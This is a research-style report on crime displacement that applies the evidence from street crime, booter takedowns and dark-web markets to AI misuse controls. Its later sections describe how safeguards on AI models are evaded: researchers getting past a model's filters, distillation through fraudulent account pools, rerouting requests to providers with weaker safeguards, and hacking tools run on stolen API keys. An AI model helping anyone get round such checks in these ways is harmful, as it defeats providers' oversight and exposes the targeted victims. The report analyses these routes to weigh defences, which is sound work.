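Early reviews found less displacement than critics of situational prevention had predicted. Eck reviewed 33 studies in 1993, and 91% of them found little or no displacement. A year later, René Hesseling reviewed 55 studies and reported that 40% found none, which is less reassuring because it means most found at least some.

The most cited review is *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, by Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers (2009). They started with more than 200 evaluations of situational measures, of which 102 gave some information on displacement or diffusion. Many of these looked at several areas or types of crime, so together they contained 574 separate tests. Displacement appeared in 26% of the tests and diffusion in 27%. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing breaks down 572 of the tests by form.

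| What changed | Tests | Displacement observed | Diffusion observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Type of crime | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |

Diffusion was as common as displacement across all the tests in this review, which is how people often summarise it. This is only because nearly half of the tests were about place, where diffusion was much more common. Displacement was more common than diffusion in each of the other four forms. Across the 300 tests of those four forms, displacement occurred in 28% and diffusion in 17%.

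These percentages are rough. Two reviewers judged whether each result was "consistent with" displacement, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *About the Data Presented in Table 1* warns that many of the evaluations were too weak to support a confident judgement. Researchers may also have tested for changes of time or target mainly where they had reason to expect them, which would raise those rates. A count of tests also doesn't measure how much crime moved. Only 13 of the 102 studies had enough data to estimate that. They covered only displacement from one place to another, and when it occurred, it was on average smaller than the benefit.

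Some individual cases are more encouraging about the less-studied forms of displacement. New identification procedures in Sweden greatly reduced cheque fraud, and researchers found no increase in a range of other crimes that the fraudsters might have turned to. Tighter security at cash machines in New York and Los Angeles in the early 1990s reduced robberies there, with no sign of a shift to robbing banks or people elsewhere. Researchers also examined 383 buffer zones around neighbourhoods in the New Deal for Communities, a large British regeneration programme. Crime appeared to have moved into only 2% of the zones, while 23% showed diffusion. Changes in the type of crime followed the same pattern, with displacement in at most 5% of the zones and diffusion in more than 20%. But the programme also spent money on the neighbourhoods in many other ways, so it is a poor guide to what happens when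 someone blocks one opportunity and changes nothing else.

Reviews of policing at particular places have reached similar conclusions about nearby streets. In 16 evaluations with usable figures, crime in the treated areas fell by 13% to 28% relative to the control areas, depending on which results are used from studies that reported several. In the buffer areas around them it fell by 4% to 12%, though the 4% fall could easily be chance. The benefit tended to spread to the buffers when police worked on the causes of a local problem, but there was no overall change there when police simply sent more officers. Cody Telep and colleagues found much the same in 2014 for policing across larger areas.

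*Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviews 65 studies with 78 tests of policing at crime hot spots, 27 of them randomised experiments. In 62 of the tests, crime or disorder fell noticeably. On average, nearby areas also benefited. EUCPN's *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022), a briefing from the European Union's crime prevention network, likewise concludes that offenders giving up and benefits spreading often outweigh displacement.

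Averages like these can hide opposite effects on different crimes. In the studies that Braga and colleagues collected, extra policing in Newark, New Jersey, also reduced shootings and serious assaults in the surrounding streets, but robbery there increased. In Camden, also in New Jersey, violence, burglary and drug crime fell in the surrounding area too, but vehicle crime moved there. Robbers and car thieves want money or goods, and that motive remains when police make one area harder to target.

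### Jersey City and Bogotá

Most evaluations treat displacement as a secondary question, but David Weisburd and colleagues designed a study in Jersey City specifically to look for it. They had police concentrate on small, high-crime sites and tracked what happened in the one or two blocks around each. Braga and colleagues report that prostitution fell by 45% at one site and drug crime by 58% at another, and that both also declined in the surrounding blocks. Weisburd's team also observed the areas and interviewed people the police had arrested, so they had more than crime counts to show what offenders had done. Few offenders had moved, partly because they were wary of working in places that other offenders controlled.

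This is unusually good evidence about street markets, where sellers depend on customers knowing where to find them. The researchers had also planned to include a burglary site, but they dropped it because police had not put enough effort into it. The best-known study of displacement therefore provides no evidence about offenders who need neither a regular place nor customers, and who more closely resemble online intruders.

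The strongest contrary evidence comes from Colombia. In *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2017) worked with the city of Bogotá on an experiment covering 1,919 streets with moderate to high crime (each a stretch between two junctions). They randomly chose 756 streets to receive an extra 77 minutes of police patrol a day, on top of about 92. They also chose 201 for better lighting and rubbish clearance, and some streets received both interventions. The extra patrols lasted eight months in 2016.

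The experiment was large enough for Blattman and colleagues to look for much smaller effects than earlier researchers could. They compared streets within 250 metres of a treated street with streets farther away, including almost 78,000 nearby streets that were not part of the experiment. Because so many treated streets were close together, the usual statistical formulas would have exaggerated the precision of the results. So they reran the random assignment many times on a computer to see how often chance alone would produce differences as large as the ones they found.

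Neither measure had much effect on its own. Streets that received both had 57% fewer reported crimes, but there were few such streets. Crime rose slightly on nearby streets, and because there were tens of thousands of them, the increases added up. The best estimate is that the programme raised total reported crimes in the city by about 1,000, or 2.6%, with about 1,384 more property crimes (including robberies) and 369 fewer violent crimes.

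All of these totals are uncertain. The 90% confidence interval for the overall increase includes zero, and the rise in property crime is only just significant at the same level. But the results rule out a reduction in crime across Bogotá of more than one or two per cent from the programme. Blattman and colleagues think that people who steal have a lasting motive and move when police appear, whereas a drunken fight that does not happen tonight will probably not happen tomorrow. The mayor's office attributed 81% of the city's murders in 2015 to fights.

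Blattman and colleagues also point out that the typical earlier hot spots study has fewer than 30 treated places, far too few to detect a small increase in crime on each of the surrounding streets. Pooling many such studies helps, but in their view the pooled estimates are much less certain than they appear. The worked example above has the same weakness.

The Bogotá experiment provides limited evidence about situational prevention because it tested patrols more than situational measures. A patrol raises the risk to a thief while the officers are in sight, but the phones and cars on the street are as easy to steal as before. The treated streets also made up only about 1% of the city, so a thief who wanted to avoid the police only had to walk around the corner. He would have no such convenient alternative if every new car had an immobiliser. A measure that covers a small share of similar targets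 is therefore likely to displace crimes committed for money, which fits both the Bogotá and the steering-lock results.

Other studies have also found displacement where offenders were determined or had easy alternatives. Melissa Dell found that Mexican drug traffickers moved their routes to neighbouring municipalities when enforcement increased. In the Indian state of Rajasthan, drunk drivers took other roads to avoid police checkpoints, although night-time accidents still fell by 17% and deaths by 25%. But these conditions do not always produce displacement. When police guarded certain buildings in Buenos Aires around the clock after a terrorist attack, car thefts on those blocks fell by 75%, and researchers found no increase one or two blocks away.

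### The forms that researchers have rarely tested

Someone using an AI agent who meets an obstacle can switch to a different model, have the agent try another way into the same network, or pick a different victim, all without going anywhere. These are changes of method and target, in the terms used for street crime. Only 9% of the tests in Guerette and Bowers's review were for changes of method and 14% for changes of target, while 5% were for changes of time. Guerette and Bowers also thought the tests for changes of method were generally too poorly designed to give a reliable answer.

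The hot spots research does not fill the gap. About two in five of the studies that Braga and colleagues reviewed did not measure displacement, and nearly all the rest looked only at nearby streets or other hours of the day. An experiment in St. Louis is a partial exception. Police patrolled places with a lot of gun violence, and gun assaults fell where officers also stopped people and vehicles on their own initiative. Researchers found that assaults without guns did not rise instead. This is limited evidence that people do not automatically switch to another weapon, though it concerns violence, which also tended not to move elsewhere in Bogotá.

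One study found that after an English city put gates across the alleys behind some of its terraced houses, some burglars who had used the back door started coming in through the front. They took time to switch, and many others did not switch at all. Burglary in the area still fell substantially overall.

That delay matters because most evaluations end within two years of the start of the measure, and often much sooner. Street offenders can take far longer to adapt. Car thieves needed about ten years to find an electronic way round immobilisers, and a researcher who counted crimes for only the first two years would have missed it. If agents help offenders find new methods in days or weeks, a short evaluation would capture more of the displacement, but the measure would also have had less time to prevent crime before offenders got round it.

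Displaced offenders may also move to places or crimes that an evaluation does not measure. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing mentions crimes in other police areas, for which an evaluator may have no figures, and crimes that victims seldom report. It also gives internet fraud as an example of an offence that is hard to detect. If some of the burglars and car thieves in these studies had turned to fraud, almost none of the evaluations would have detected the change.

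Researchers and journals may also prefer to publish successes. All but two of the policing evaluations described above had been published, so their reviewers used a statistical method that estimates how many studies with disappointing results are missing and corrects for them. In the most favourable reading of the data, the correction reduced the estimated fall in crime from about 29% to 17% in the treated areas and from 13% to 9% in the neighbouring buffer areas. The corrected estimates still showed a benefit in the buffers, but no such correction can account for displacement that nobody tried to measure.

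It is hard to choose a buffer for AI misuse because an offender can use any model and target any victim with an internet connection, so there is no equivalent to a ring of surrounding streets. A provider that blocks a fraudster can watch its own users and report that misuse of its service has fallen, much as an evaluator in Bogotá could report a fall in crime on one treated street. To find out whether the fraud has stopped, someone would have to combine the provider's records with those of other providers. They would also need reports from the banks and companies that the fraudster might attack next, because nobody can monitor open-weight models on private machines.

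## Displacement in online crime

Burglars may avoid a new area because they don't know its streets, but customers of a hacking service that has closed can find and pay for another within minutes. Online crime is therefore a closer comparison for AI misuse than burglary or car theft.

Besides making distance less of an obstacle, the internet makes illegal services easier to find. Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2021), in *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing*, point out that newcomers to an offline drug market have to learn from other people where it is, whereas illegal online services advertise and appear in search results. A customer can buy from a provider abroad as easily as from one at home, even if the police at home have no power to arrest that provider. New services are also cheap to set up because operators can copy ready-made scripts and websites.

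Offenders can also move online from elsewhere. Chip-and-PIN cards, which Britain adopted in the mid-2000s, are hard to copy and require the buyer to enter a secret number, so a thief cannot easily use a stolen one in a shop. But as with Britain's steering locks, the new protection covered only part of what thieves could attack. At first, people buying over the phone or internet still only had to give the card's details. Fraud with lost and stolen cards fell after the change, while fraud without the card rose for several years. Some of that rise would have happened anyway, since people were doing much more of their shopping online.

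### Attacks for hire

The best evidence on displacement in online crime comes from services that sell denial-of-service attacks. These attacks flood a website or home internet connection with enough traffic to stop it working. People call the services "booters" because many customers use them to boot opponents out of online games. Subscriptions start at a few dollars a month, and customers need no technical skill.

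Booters are services that carry out denial-of-service attacks for a fee, and researchers can measure these attacks unusually well. Many of the attacks rely on reflection, in which the attacker sends small requests to badly configured machines using the victim's address as the forged sender. The machines then send much larger replies to the victim. Researchers at Cambridge run decoys that look like these machines and record each attempt to use them. Most booters also publish running totals of their attacks. If police close one booter and its customers move to another, their attacks should still appear in the data, whereas researchers studying burglary can lose track of offenders who move beyond the buffer area monitored around the original location.

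### Arrests, seizures, a forum and some adverts

Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, used five years of these records to compare different kinds of police action. They modelled weekly attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for the upward trend and the time of year, and found five periods when attacks fell well below what the model predicted. Each period began close to a known event.

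| Event | What happened | Fall in attacks | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums, October 2016 | A large hacking forum removed its section for booters | 30% | 13 weeks |
| vDOS, December 2017 | A British court sentenced a teenager over his part in a large booter | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Webstresser, April 2018 | Police seized the biggest booter and arrested its alleged administrators | 21% | 3 weeks |
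| Mirai, October 2018 | An American court sentenced one of the creators of a network of hijacked devices | 40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI operation, December 2018 | The FBI seized 15 domain names and announced three arrests | 32% | 10 weeks |

The largest fall in attacks followed a court sentence, but it probably had other causes. Similar cases had little effect, and Collier and colleagues suggest in their 2021 paper that some large booters had temporarily shut down at the time for unrelated reasons. Arrests did not reliably reduce attacks either. Of 45 arrests in five campaigns, 38 were in campaigns that produced no detectable change in attacks. Booter operators said in interviews that they rarely noticed court cases and assumed that the people caught had made mistakes they would avoid themselves.

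Closing Webstresser, the biggest booter of its day, had only a brief effect, and within a few weeks the market looked much as it had before. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, presumably in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

The FBI operation in December 2018 closed two of the three largest booters. The third ended up with about 60% of the market, a clear case of displacement. Reflection attacks then stayed roughly flat, but from March 2019 the attack totals published by booters began to grow again. Collier and colleagues think booters were moving from reflection to networks of hijacked devices, which the decoys cannot detect. Anyone who relied on the decoys alone would have missed this change and overestimated the operation's success.

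The longest fall in attacks came from closing the section of HackForums where people advertised and compared booters. The forum's owner removed it and banned the adverts after a phone call from an FBI agent. A replacement forum attracted almost 800 members but closed in 2018, and the community scattered into small chat channels that each promoted a single service.

Collier and colleagues searched the data for falls in attacks and then matched them to events. With so many arrests and court cases to choose from, some matches could be coincidences. Coincidence is less likely for Webstresser, because attacks fell significantly in the United States and several European countries but not in Russia, where booter operators had little reason to fear extradition.

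From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency paid Google to show adverts to young people in Britain who searched for booters, which are services that sell denial-of-service attacks. The adverts warned that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets had grown steadily through 2017, but they stopped growing while the adverts ran, even as attacks on American targets grew faster than before. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds. Attacks began to rise again within a few months of its end, and similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

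The adverts probably worked on newcomers, because established customers already knew where to go. A warning that appears just as someone looks for an illegal service is much like a posted sign, which is a standard way of removing excuses in situational prevention. Collier and colleagues, however, describe the adverts as changing behaviour rather than as situational prevention.

### The seizures of 2022 and 2023

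A much larger operation began on 14 December 2022, when the FBI seized the domain names of 48 booters, about half of those then operating. A second wave in May 2023 hit 11 booters, nine of them for the second time. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, measured the results with two networks of decoys, a security company's records and the booters' own totals. Some of the researchers had helped the police choose targets, and they hosted the warning page that replaced the seized sites, so they could count the people who tried to visit those sites.

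| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11 |
| Booters that returned | 25 (52%) | 11 (100%) |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Attacks worldwide | Fell by 20–40%, for at most about six weeks | No clear change |

Most of the booters that returned used a domain name very like the old one, but the new sites received 80% to 90% fewer visits than the old ones. Attacks nevertheless recovered fully, so the remaining demand must have gone elsewhere. According to *Taking Down Booters*, Light Blue Touchpaper's summary of the research, the two biggest booters survived both waves at about the same size, and the recovery came from many smaller services. No single survivor took over the market as one had in 2018.

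Visits to the warning page give some idea of how easily people could switch. A quarter of the internet addresses that reached it had tried more than one of the seized sites, so at least that share of customers probably already knew of alternatives. Very few visitors hid their addresses, which suggests that most were inexperienced.

The size of the first fall is uncertain. The regression coefficients in the paper imply that attacks were 39% and 43% below the expected level in the two decoy networks, but only 16% below it in the security company's records of the same kind of attack and 13% below it in the booters' own totals. The 95% range for the 39% figure runs from about 3% to 62%. Attacks often decline around Christmas anyway, and Vu and colleagues warn that the seizures alone may have reduced attacks by less than their estimates suggest.

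The second wave may have done so little because it was smaller and mostly hit operators who had already lost a site and chosen to carry on. Less committed operators had left after the first wave. The nine booters that police seized twice also became quicker at setting up replacements. The median time from registering a new domain to having a working site on it was eight hours for new sites set up after the first wave, and one hour for these nine after the second.

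Police have continued these operations since. The U.S. Justice Department's *Law Enforcement Seizes 9 DDoS-for-Hire Webpages as Part of Global Crackdown* (2025) reports that Poland arrested four administrators, several of whom had run sites seized in earlier operations. In April 2026, according to CERT-EU, the European Union's cybersecurity service, an operation in 21 countries took down 53 domains and sent warnings to more than 75,000 users. Booters have nonetheless "continued to proliferate", according to the U.S. Justice Department's *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown* (2026). Greig's *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* (2026) reports that in September the department seized NightmareStresser, a booter linked to a domain it had already seized in 2022. These announcements give figures for seizures and arrests but not for attacks, so they do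 not establish whether repeating the operations for years has worked better than the two waves that Vu and colleagues measured.

### Drug markets on the dark web

Dark-web markets are websites where people sell drugs and other illegal goods, reachable only through software that hides users' IP addresses. They usually take payment in Bitcoin, which keeps a public record of every transaction. In *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (2019), ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues used that record to follow users after 24 markets closed between 2011 and 2019. Police raided nine of the markets, operators closed 12 to steal their customers' money, and three shut down voluntarily.

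Total trade across the markets fell after each closure but recovered within nine days on average, and within three days half the time. On average, about two-thirds of the users who moved in the first week chose the same new market, typically the one with the most trade.

ElBahrawy and colleagues estimated how many users moved by looking at people who traded on a given day and had also traded in the previous week. Five days after a closure, the number of these returning users on other markets was 85% of the number expected without the closure. This figure describes regular users, but about 38% of all users in the data made only one transaction, and many of them may never have intended to come back.

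The people who moved were also the heaviest users. The median user who switched markets had traded about $3,900 in total, ten times as much as the median user who did not. This explains how trade could recover so quickly even though some people stopped.

Other research suggests that a broad police operation can do somewhat better. Collier and colleagues cite a study of Operation Onymous, in which police from 17 countries closed several markets in 2014. The number of active dealers fell for around two months, and drug purchases fell less, but the study found no long-term effect on trade.

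In 2017, police tried to exploit users' tendency to move together. In Operation Bayonet, the FBI closed AlphaBay, then the largest market, without revealing that it was responsible. Many AlphaBay users fled to a smaller market, Hansa, which Dutch police had secretly taken over. During the 27 days they ran Hansa, the police turned off the encryption of private messages and collected addresses. They then closed the market and announced the operation.

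van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018), in *Lost in the Dream?*, examined all 220 sellers who joined the forum of another market, Dream Market, that July and August. They traced 131 of them, or 60%, to the closed markets. About half of the 220 had sold on AlphaBay alone, 8% on both markets and only 2% on Hansa alone. The other 40% had no traceable history. These percentages describe Dream Market's newcomers, and they do not reveal what share of AlphaBay's sellers moved. AlphaBay had more than 40,000 sellers, according to the American attorney general, so the 220 can have included only a tiny fraction of them.

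Van Wegberg and Verburgh think that Hansa's sellers were frightened into hiding their pasts. A seller on these markets depends on a reputation tied to a username and a cryptographic key that proves who he is. If he abandons both, he can open a new account for free, but he loses his record of honest dealing. A third of the sellers the researchers could trace had changed their name, their key or both. Some of those with no traceable history may have been old sellers who had hidden their pasts more thoroughly.

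The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Hansa had only a small share of trade before the operation, so we would expect few of Dream Market's new sellers to come from it even if the operation had frightened nobody. Some of the sellers with no history were probably genuine beginners.

Markets have since made it easier for sellers to keep their reputations when they move. Archetyp, a large drug market, encouraged sellers to publish signed messages that linked their new accounts to their old ones. When it closed in June 2025, sellers reappeared on forums within hours and proved their identities to buyers, according to the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime's *An archetypal drug market*. Keeping their reputations lowered their switching cost, meaning the time, money, skill and risk involved in moving to the next-best option.

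### Why some effects last longer than others

The longest fall in attacks after a booter closure lasted 13 weeks, whereas thieves took about ten years to find electronic ways around car immobilisers. Immobilisers made the car itself harder to steal, but closing a booter leaves its victims as easy to attack as before. Some closures still worked much better than others, which seems to depend on who left the market and why.

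Casual customers are the easiest to lose because they give up at small obstacles. After PayPal stopped processing payments for vDOS, only 11% of the customers who had used it switched to Bitcoin. Some of the other 89% may have found a booter that still took PayPal, and vDOS probably stayed profitable, but most customers evidently did not think it worth learning a new way to pay. Booters rely on a steady supply of casual customers, most of whom are young, buy a few attacks and soon lose interest. A measure that discourages beginners can therefore shrink the market even if no regulars stop. By contrast, the heavy traders on dark-web markets kept going because they had good reason to.

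Skilled administrators are harder to replace than websites. Collier and colleagues interviewed nine booter operators and found that many smaller services resold the attack power of larger ones. One operator got 70% of his capacity from other sites. About 50 booters were active at any time, but they depended on a small number of people who did the tedious and risky work of keeping the servers running. Several of these people quit after the FBI's operation in 2018, and the services that relied on them failed or disappointed their customers. The risk of arrest seems to have mattered most when the work was boring and poorly paid.

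Distrust may last longer than the fall in attacks, though its effect is harder to measure. Around the first wave of seizures in 2022, the NCA set up fake booters that showed people a warning after they registered. These sites received about 7,000 visits in two months, and interest faded within about a week. But HackForums users warned one another about the fake sites, and Vu and colleagues found that users no longer commonly described the attacks as legal or expected the police to ignore them. Attacks still returned to their old level. A change of attitude on one forum may also mean little if the remaining customers have gone elsewhere.

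The evidence is weakest for repeated pressure. It might wear operators down, but the second wave in 2023 had no measurable effect, and the operators who came back from it were better prepared. Repetition is perhaps more useful for targeting periods of high demand. Police often seize booters just before Christmas, when more people are at home playing games, and a six-week fall covers the whole holiday.

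### What this predicts for criminal AI services and bans

None of these studies involved AI, so applying them to it is inference. The booter studies suggest that if police closed a website selling access to an AI model adapted for fraud, misuse would fall noticeably for a few weeks, about half the operators in a large operation might never return, and other services would then make up the difference. The fall should be larger if the website also supplied the model to smaller resellers, or if police simultaneously closed many services and the forums that advertised them.

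AI could make recovery from a takedown faster. Operators who lose their servers can download the same open-weight model again, so they only have to replace their hosting and customers. Booters struggled when the people who ran their servers quit out of boredom or fear of prison, but an AI agent can probably do much of that work.

Banning users from a hosted model would probably stop many casual users but few committed ones, who could open new accounts, buy stolen access or switch to an open-weight model. The number of closed accounts is therefore a poor guide to how much fraud a ban prevents. Suppose a provider bans 100 people, of whom 90 attempt one fraud a month and ten attempt 50 each. If every casual user gives up and every committed one moves elsewhere, the ban stops 90% of the offenders but only 15% of the attempted frauds. These numbers are invented, but in the dark-web data the heaviest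 users also tended to move.

The success of the British adverts suggests that a provider could deter some people by warning them at their first suspicious request. A beginner who learns that the request is illegal, and that someone has noticed it, may not look for another model. The warning would do little to deter a professional and might prompt him to switch to an unmonitored model.

Distrust could deter customers of criminal AI services more than it deters customers of booters, because a customer of an AI service may have to reveal whom he plans to defraud and how. If police occasionally ran such services, buyers would have reason to suspect all of them. But this would not deter someone who runs an open-weight model on his own machine, since he doesn't have to trust an operator. As more offenders become able to do that, closing services will affect fewer of them.

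## Restricting access to AI models

One of Cornish and Clarke's 25 techniques is to control the tools that offenders use, as Britain did when it banned possession of devices for keyless car theft. Providers of hosted AI models try to do something similar, but their models have far more honest users than car theft devices do. Some of these users also make requests that look just like a criminal's. For example, a security consultant and an intruder may both ask a model to find a way into the same company's network. Every control therefore burdens some honest users, and many criminals can get around it by switching to another model.

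### Account and payment checks

A provider can first screen customers at sign-up by checking a phone number, payment card, location or identity document. These checks deter people who are unwilling to give false details, but they do much less against organised groups. Anthropic does not serve customers in China, but its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, reports that the Chinese company Alibaba was using nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to train its own models on answers from Anthropic's model Claude, a practice known as distillation. When Anthropic closed those accounts, Alibaba quickly switched to a second pool.

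Anthropic can also require proof of identity from accounts that show signs of abuse, such as reselling access, and it bans those that fail to provide it. Checking only suspicious accounts spares most customers the trouble, but it misses abusers who have not yet looked suspicious. A determined group can also pass the check. One Russian-speaking group in the same report kept a stock of accounts that had passed identity checks on exchanges and online marketplaces.

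Checking every user's identity is harder still. On 12 June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it cut off every user. Fable 5 was not generally available again until 1 July. If providers checked every customer's identity, the checks would mainly burden people who lack documents or have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as dissidents and some journalists.

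### Refusals and filters

A provider can also control what the model will do for someone who already has an account. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look harmful. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers on Fable 5 to block many requests that were probably harmless. With this safety margin, fewer harmful requests get through, and someone who finds a small gap in the filter will probably reach only harmless answers.

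A safety margin in the filters makes the model less useful to honest users. Anthropic's head of product management for research told Axios that Fable 5 might block some legitimate security work (*Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026). The American order followed a report from Amazon researchers who got past the filters and used the model to identify several software flaws. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts routine coding more often.

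Safeguards can wrongly block many requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, while still blocking areas such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic had thus decided within two months of the launch that most of the original blocks were unnecessary.

Filters also work badly when a harmful request and a useful one look the same. Anthropic describes two researchers who used Claude to design or redesign toxins, one of them in a search for new painkillers. The filters let most of this work through because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known biological weapons. The company did not accuse either researcher of intending harm, but it concluded that a filter cannot reliably detect intent in such technical work. It now thinks it can safely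 offer its most advanced biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users.

A provider can also vary what its model refuses depending on the user. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a wider range of requests from people flagged as high risk. Unlike a ban, this keeps the person on a service that the provider can monitor. But users who are wrongly flagged also get less help and may not know why.

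### Tiers for verified users

If filters have to block honest professionals, a provider can let those professionals apply to have some filters removed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one model, released in November. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's programme for security professionals has had three levels of access since October, according to *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The safeguards on Anthropic's general models block most cybersecurity work.

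OpenAI has a similar system. In April, it gave more powerful capabilities to users who accepted more thorough verification, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). In September, it released GPT-6 Astra to the public, although the model was its first to reach the company's "Critical" level for hacking. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human guidance. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get Astra's most advanced hacking capabilities. In November, OpenAI added a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, offered at first to a small number of approved customers, according to Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026).

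Applying takes time, and success is uncertain. OpenAI may ask applicants about their identity, organisation and planned defensive work, and it does not approve everyone. When Anthropic first restricted a model in this way, in April 2026, only about 50 organisations had access. Others spent two months lobbying for it, according to Axios, before the company extended access to more than 200 companies and governments. A hospital or a freelance researcher has less lobbying influence than a bank. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* describes how Anthropic also required early participants to keep their findings confidential, then relaxed this rule after critics warned that smaller organisations would remain exposed. Those who are accepted also give up some privacy. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes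 security specialists accepting closer monitoring in exchange for fewer filters.

Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos models in the cases it reported, apart from one distillation campaign. That is not surprising for Mythos, which has few users, all of them vetted. Fable is a better test of whether the tiers work because it is open to everyone, but it was on the market for less than three months of the period covered and offline for nearly three weeks of that time. Tiers also make vetted organisations targets for criminals, who have tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes. One group tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased version of Claude, and all of them failed.

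A provider can avoid some of this vetting by supplying a result instead of the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run Mythos in the background and give the customer only a list of flaws or a suggested fix, so the customer cannot ask the model to build an attack. This tier seems to burden honest users least. A list of flaws can still help someone attack the software, so Anthropic offers these scans only for code that the customer owns.

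### Bans, shared warnings and cloud companies

When filters and monitoring reveal serious misuse, a provider can ban the account. Banning accounts one at a time achieves little against a group that owns thousands, so Anthropic tries to identify the group and ban all its accounts at once. Honest people banned by mistake may lose their work as well as their access. Someone who shares a network or a reseller with an offender could easily look like part of the same group.

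A ban at one provider does not affect a user's accounts with other providers unless the first provider warns them. In 2026, Anthropic closed down a network of fake dating apps that also used other companies' models. Over two weeks in April, the operators used more than 4,700 AI personas to talk to at least 25,000 people, who had been told that everyone on the apps was human. Claude wrote the personas' messages, another company's model suggested replies for paid human workers, and a third model produced the photographs. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app, and neither the deception nor the payments were visible in any one conversation. Anthropic passed details to the other AI companies, and to Apple and Google, whose app stores had carried the apps.

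Information can also come from outside the industry. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from investigators who track the Wagner mercenary group. Sharing warnings makes it harder for an offender to start again with the same accounts or payment details. It also spreads mistakes. If one company wrongly flags an honest user, that user could lose access to several companies' models.

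Cloud companies, which rent out computers, could add a further check by verifying the identity of anyone renting enough hardware to run a large open-weight model. No such check now exists, and some offenders already use rented machines. One suspected member of the ShinyHunters extortion group used ten machines rented from Amazon to search millions of phone apps for leaked passwords and keys, and a bird-flu researcher in a country that Anthropic does not serve reached Claude through a rented American server. But a company cannot tell from the hardware alone what a customer is using the model for, and finding out would mean inspecting private work. Small firms and researchers who rent machines for a few days would bear most of the inconvenience. The check would also catch fewer people as capable models became small enough to run at home.

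### Where blocked users go

Someone blocked by one of these controls can open another account, try another provider, use stolen access, run an open-weight model or give up. Each has happened, but some have better evidence than others.

In May 2026, Anthropic's biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic does not operate. Anthropic banned the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks that connected them. The operator returned within days and within weeks was using ordinary subscriptions under new identities. Anthropic did not claim that the scientists meant any harm, but the case suggests that an organised group can recover from a ban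 fairly easily.

**Another provider or a weaker model.** The operator also changed the platform to send biology requests to other companies' models with looser safeguards. Anthropic would then have seen fewer worrying requests from the platform even if the researchers were asking as many as before.

The Chinese company Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, made a similar switch. It tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities before releasing its own GLM-5.3 but gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they judged the safeguards on both weaker. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in describing its safeguards as effective, although it also admitted that its older model was easier to exploit.

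Users who move to a weaker model can do less harm, which criminologists studying street crime would call benign displacement. The bird-flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but the filters confined this work to two of Anthropic's least capable models. Anthropic estimates that they provided mainly clerical help, far less than its best models could have given.

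**Stolen access.** Customers who use a provider's models in their own software identify themselves with a secret code called an API key, and the provider charges use of the key to their account. A thief who obtains the key can use the model under the owner's name and at the owner's expense. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist working alone attacked 42 political and media organisations and broke into at least 14. Anthropic reports that the month-long campaign relied entirely on stolen keys. ShinyHunters members used another stolen key for about three weeks. Anthropic says the thieves took all these keys from its customers, not from its own systems.

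Stolen API keys undermine account checks, because the keys' owners have already passed them. Bans are also harder to use, since closing an account punishes the company whose key was stolen. Providers can cancel the key instead, but first they have to notice that somebody else is using it.

Criminals now sell tools that can run on stolen AI keys. In *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, Pogorelec (2026) describes a study of 16 criminal forums by the security company Bitsight. One seller offered a hacking tool that runs entirely on keys supplied by the buyer. The seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 machines, which Bitsight could not verify.

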